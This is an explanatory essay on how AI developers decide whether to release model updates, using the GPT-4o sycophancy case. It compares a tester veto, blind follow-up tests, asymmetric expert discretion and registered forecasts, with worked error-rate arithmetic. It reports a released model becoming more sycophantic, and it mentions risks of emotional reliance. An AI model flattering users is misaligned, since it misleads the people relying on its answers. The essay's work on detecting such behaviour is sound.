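With the GPT-4o update, testers sensed a problem that the measurements missed. OpenAI's decision-makers were free to follow either the testers or the measurements, and they chose the measurements. The case does not clearly show that expert judgment is better than measurement, because the decision-makers' discretion also caused the mistake. A fixed rule that the new model could not be more sycophantic than the old one would have removed that choice, but someone would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

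Giving testers a veto would have stopped this update, but it could also stop many sound ones. If 10 of every 100 updates had a serious flaw, and testers felt uneasy about 70% of those and 30% of the rest, they would veto 7 flawed updates and 27 sound ones, so about four in five vetoes would be mistaken.

Such doubts are more useful when the developer turns them into a test. If testers dislike a model's tone, the developer can have them compare old and new responses blind, ask what bothers them, and then measure that problem on new prompts against a pass mark set beforehand. In the example, a follow-up test that catches 80% of flawed updates and wrongly stops 2.5% of sound ones would block about six flawed updates and one sound one. The developer would delay 34 releases for testing instead of cancelling them all. This approach fails if nobody can say what is wrong, and the developer must then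 decide how much weight to give an unexplained doubt.

Discretion is also safer if experts can hold back a model that passes every test but nobody can release one that fails. If 5% of substandard models pass the fixed test and experts stop half of those, only 2.5% get through. If decision-makers can also excuse failures, they will be most tempted to do so when a model is impressive and the launch date is close, as was the case with GPT-6.1 Astra. The drawback is that a badly designed test can block a good model until the developer corrects the test and reruns it on new prompts.

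Registered forecasts can help here too. If decision-makers record before a release how often they expect each kind of misbehaviour, anyone with access to the later measurements can check their judgment. The GPT-5.4 forecasts gave a useful warning about tool results but false reassurance about emotional reliance. A developer that keeps such records over many releases can learn which forecasts are reliable enough to become fixed thresholds, and where experts still need to look for themselves.
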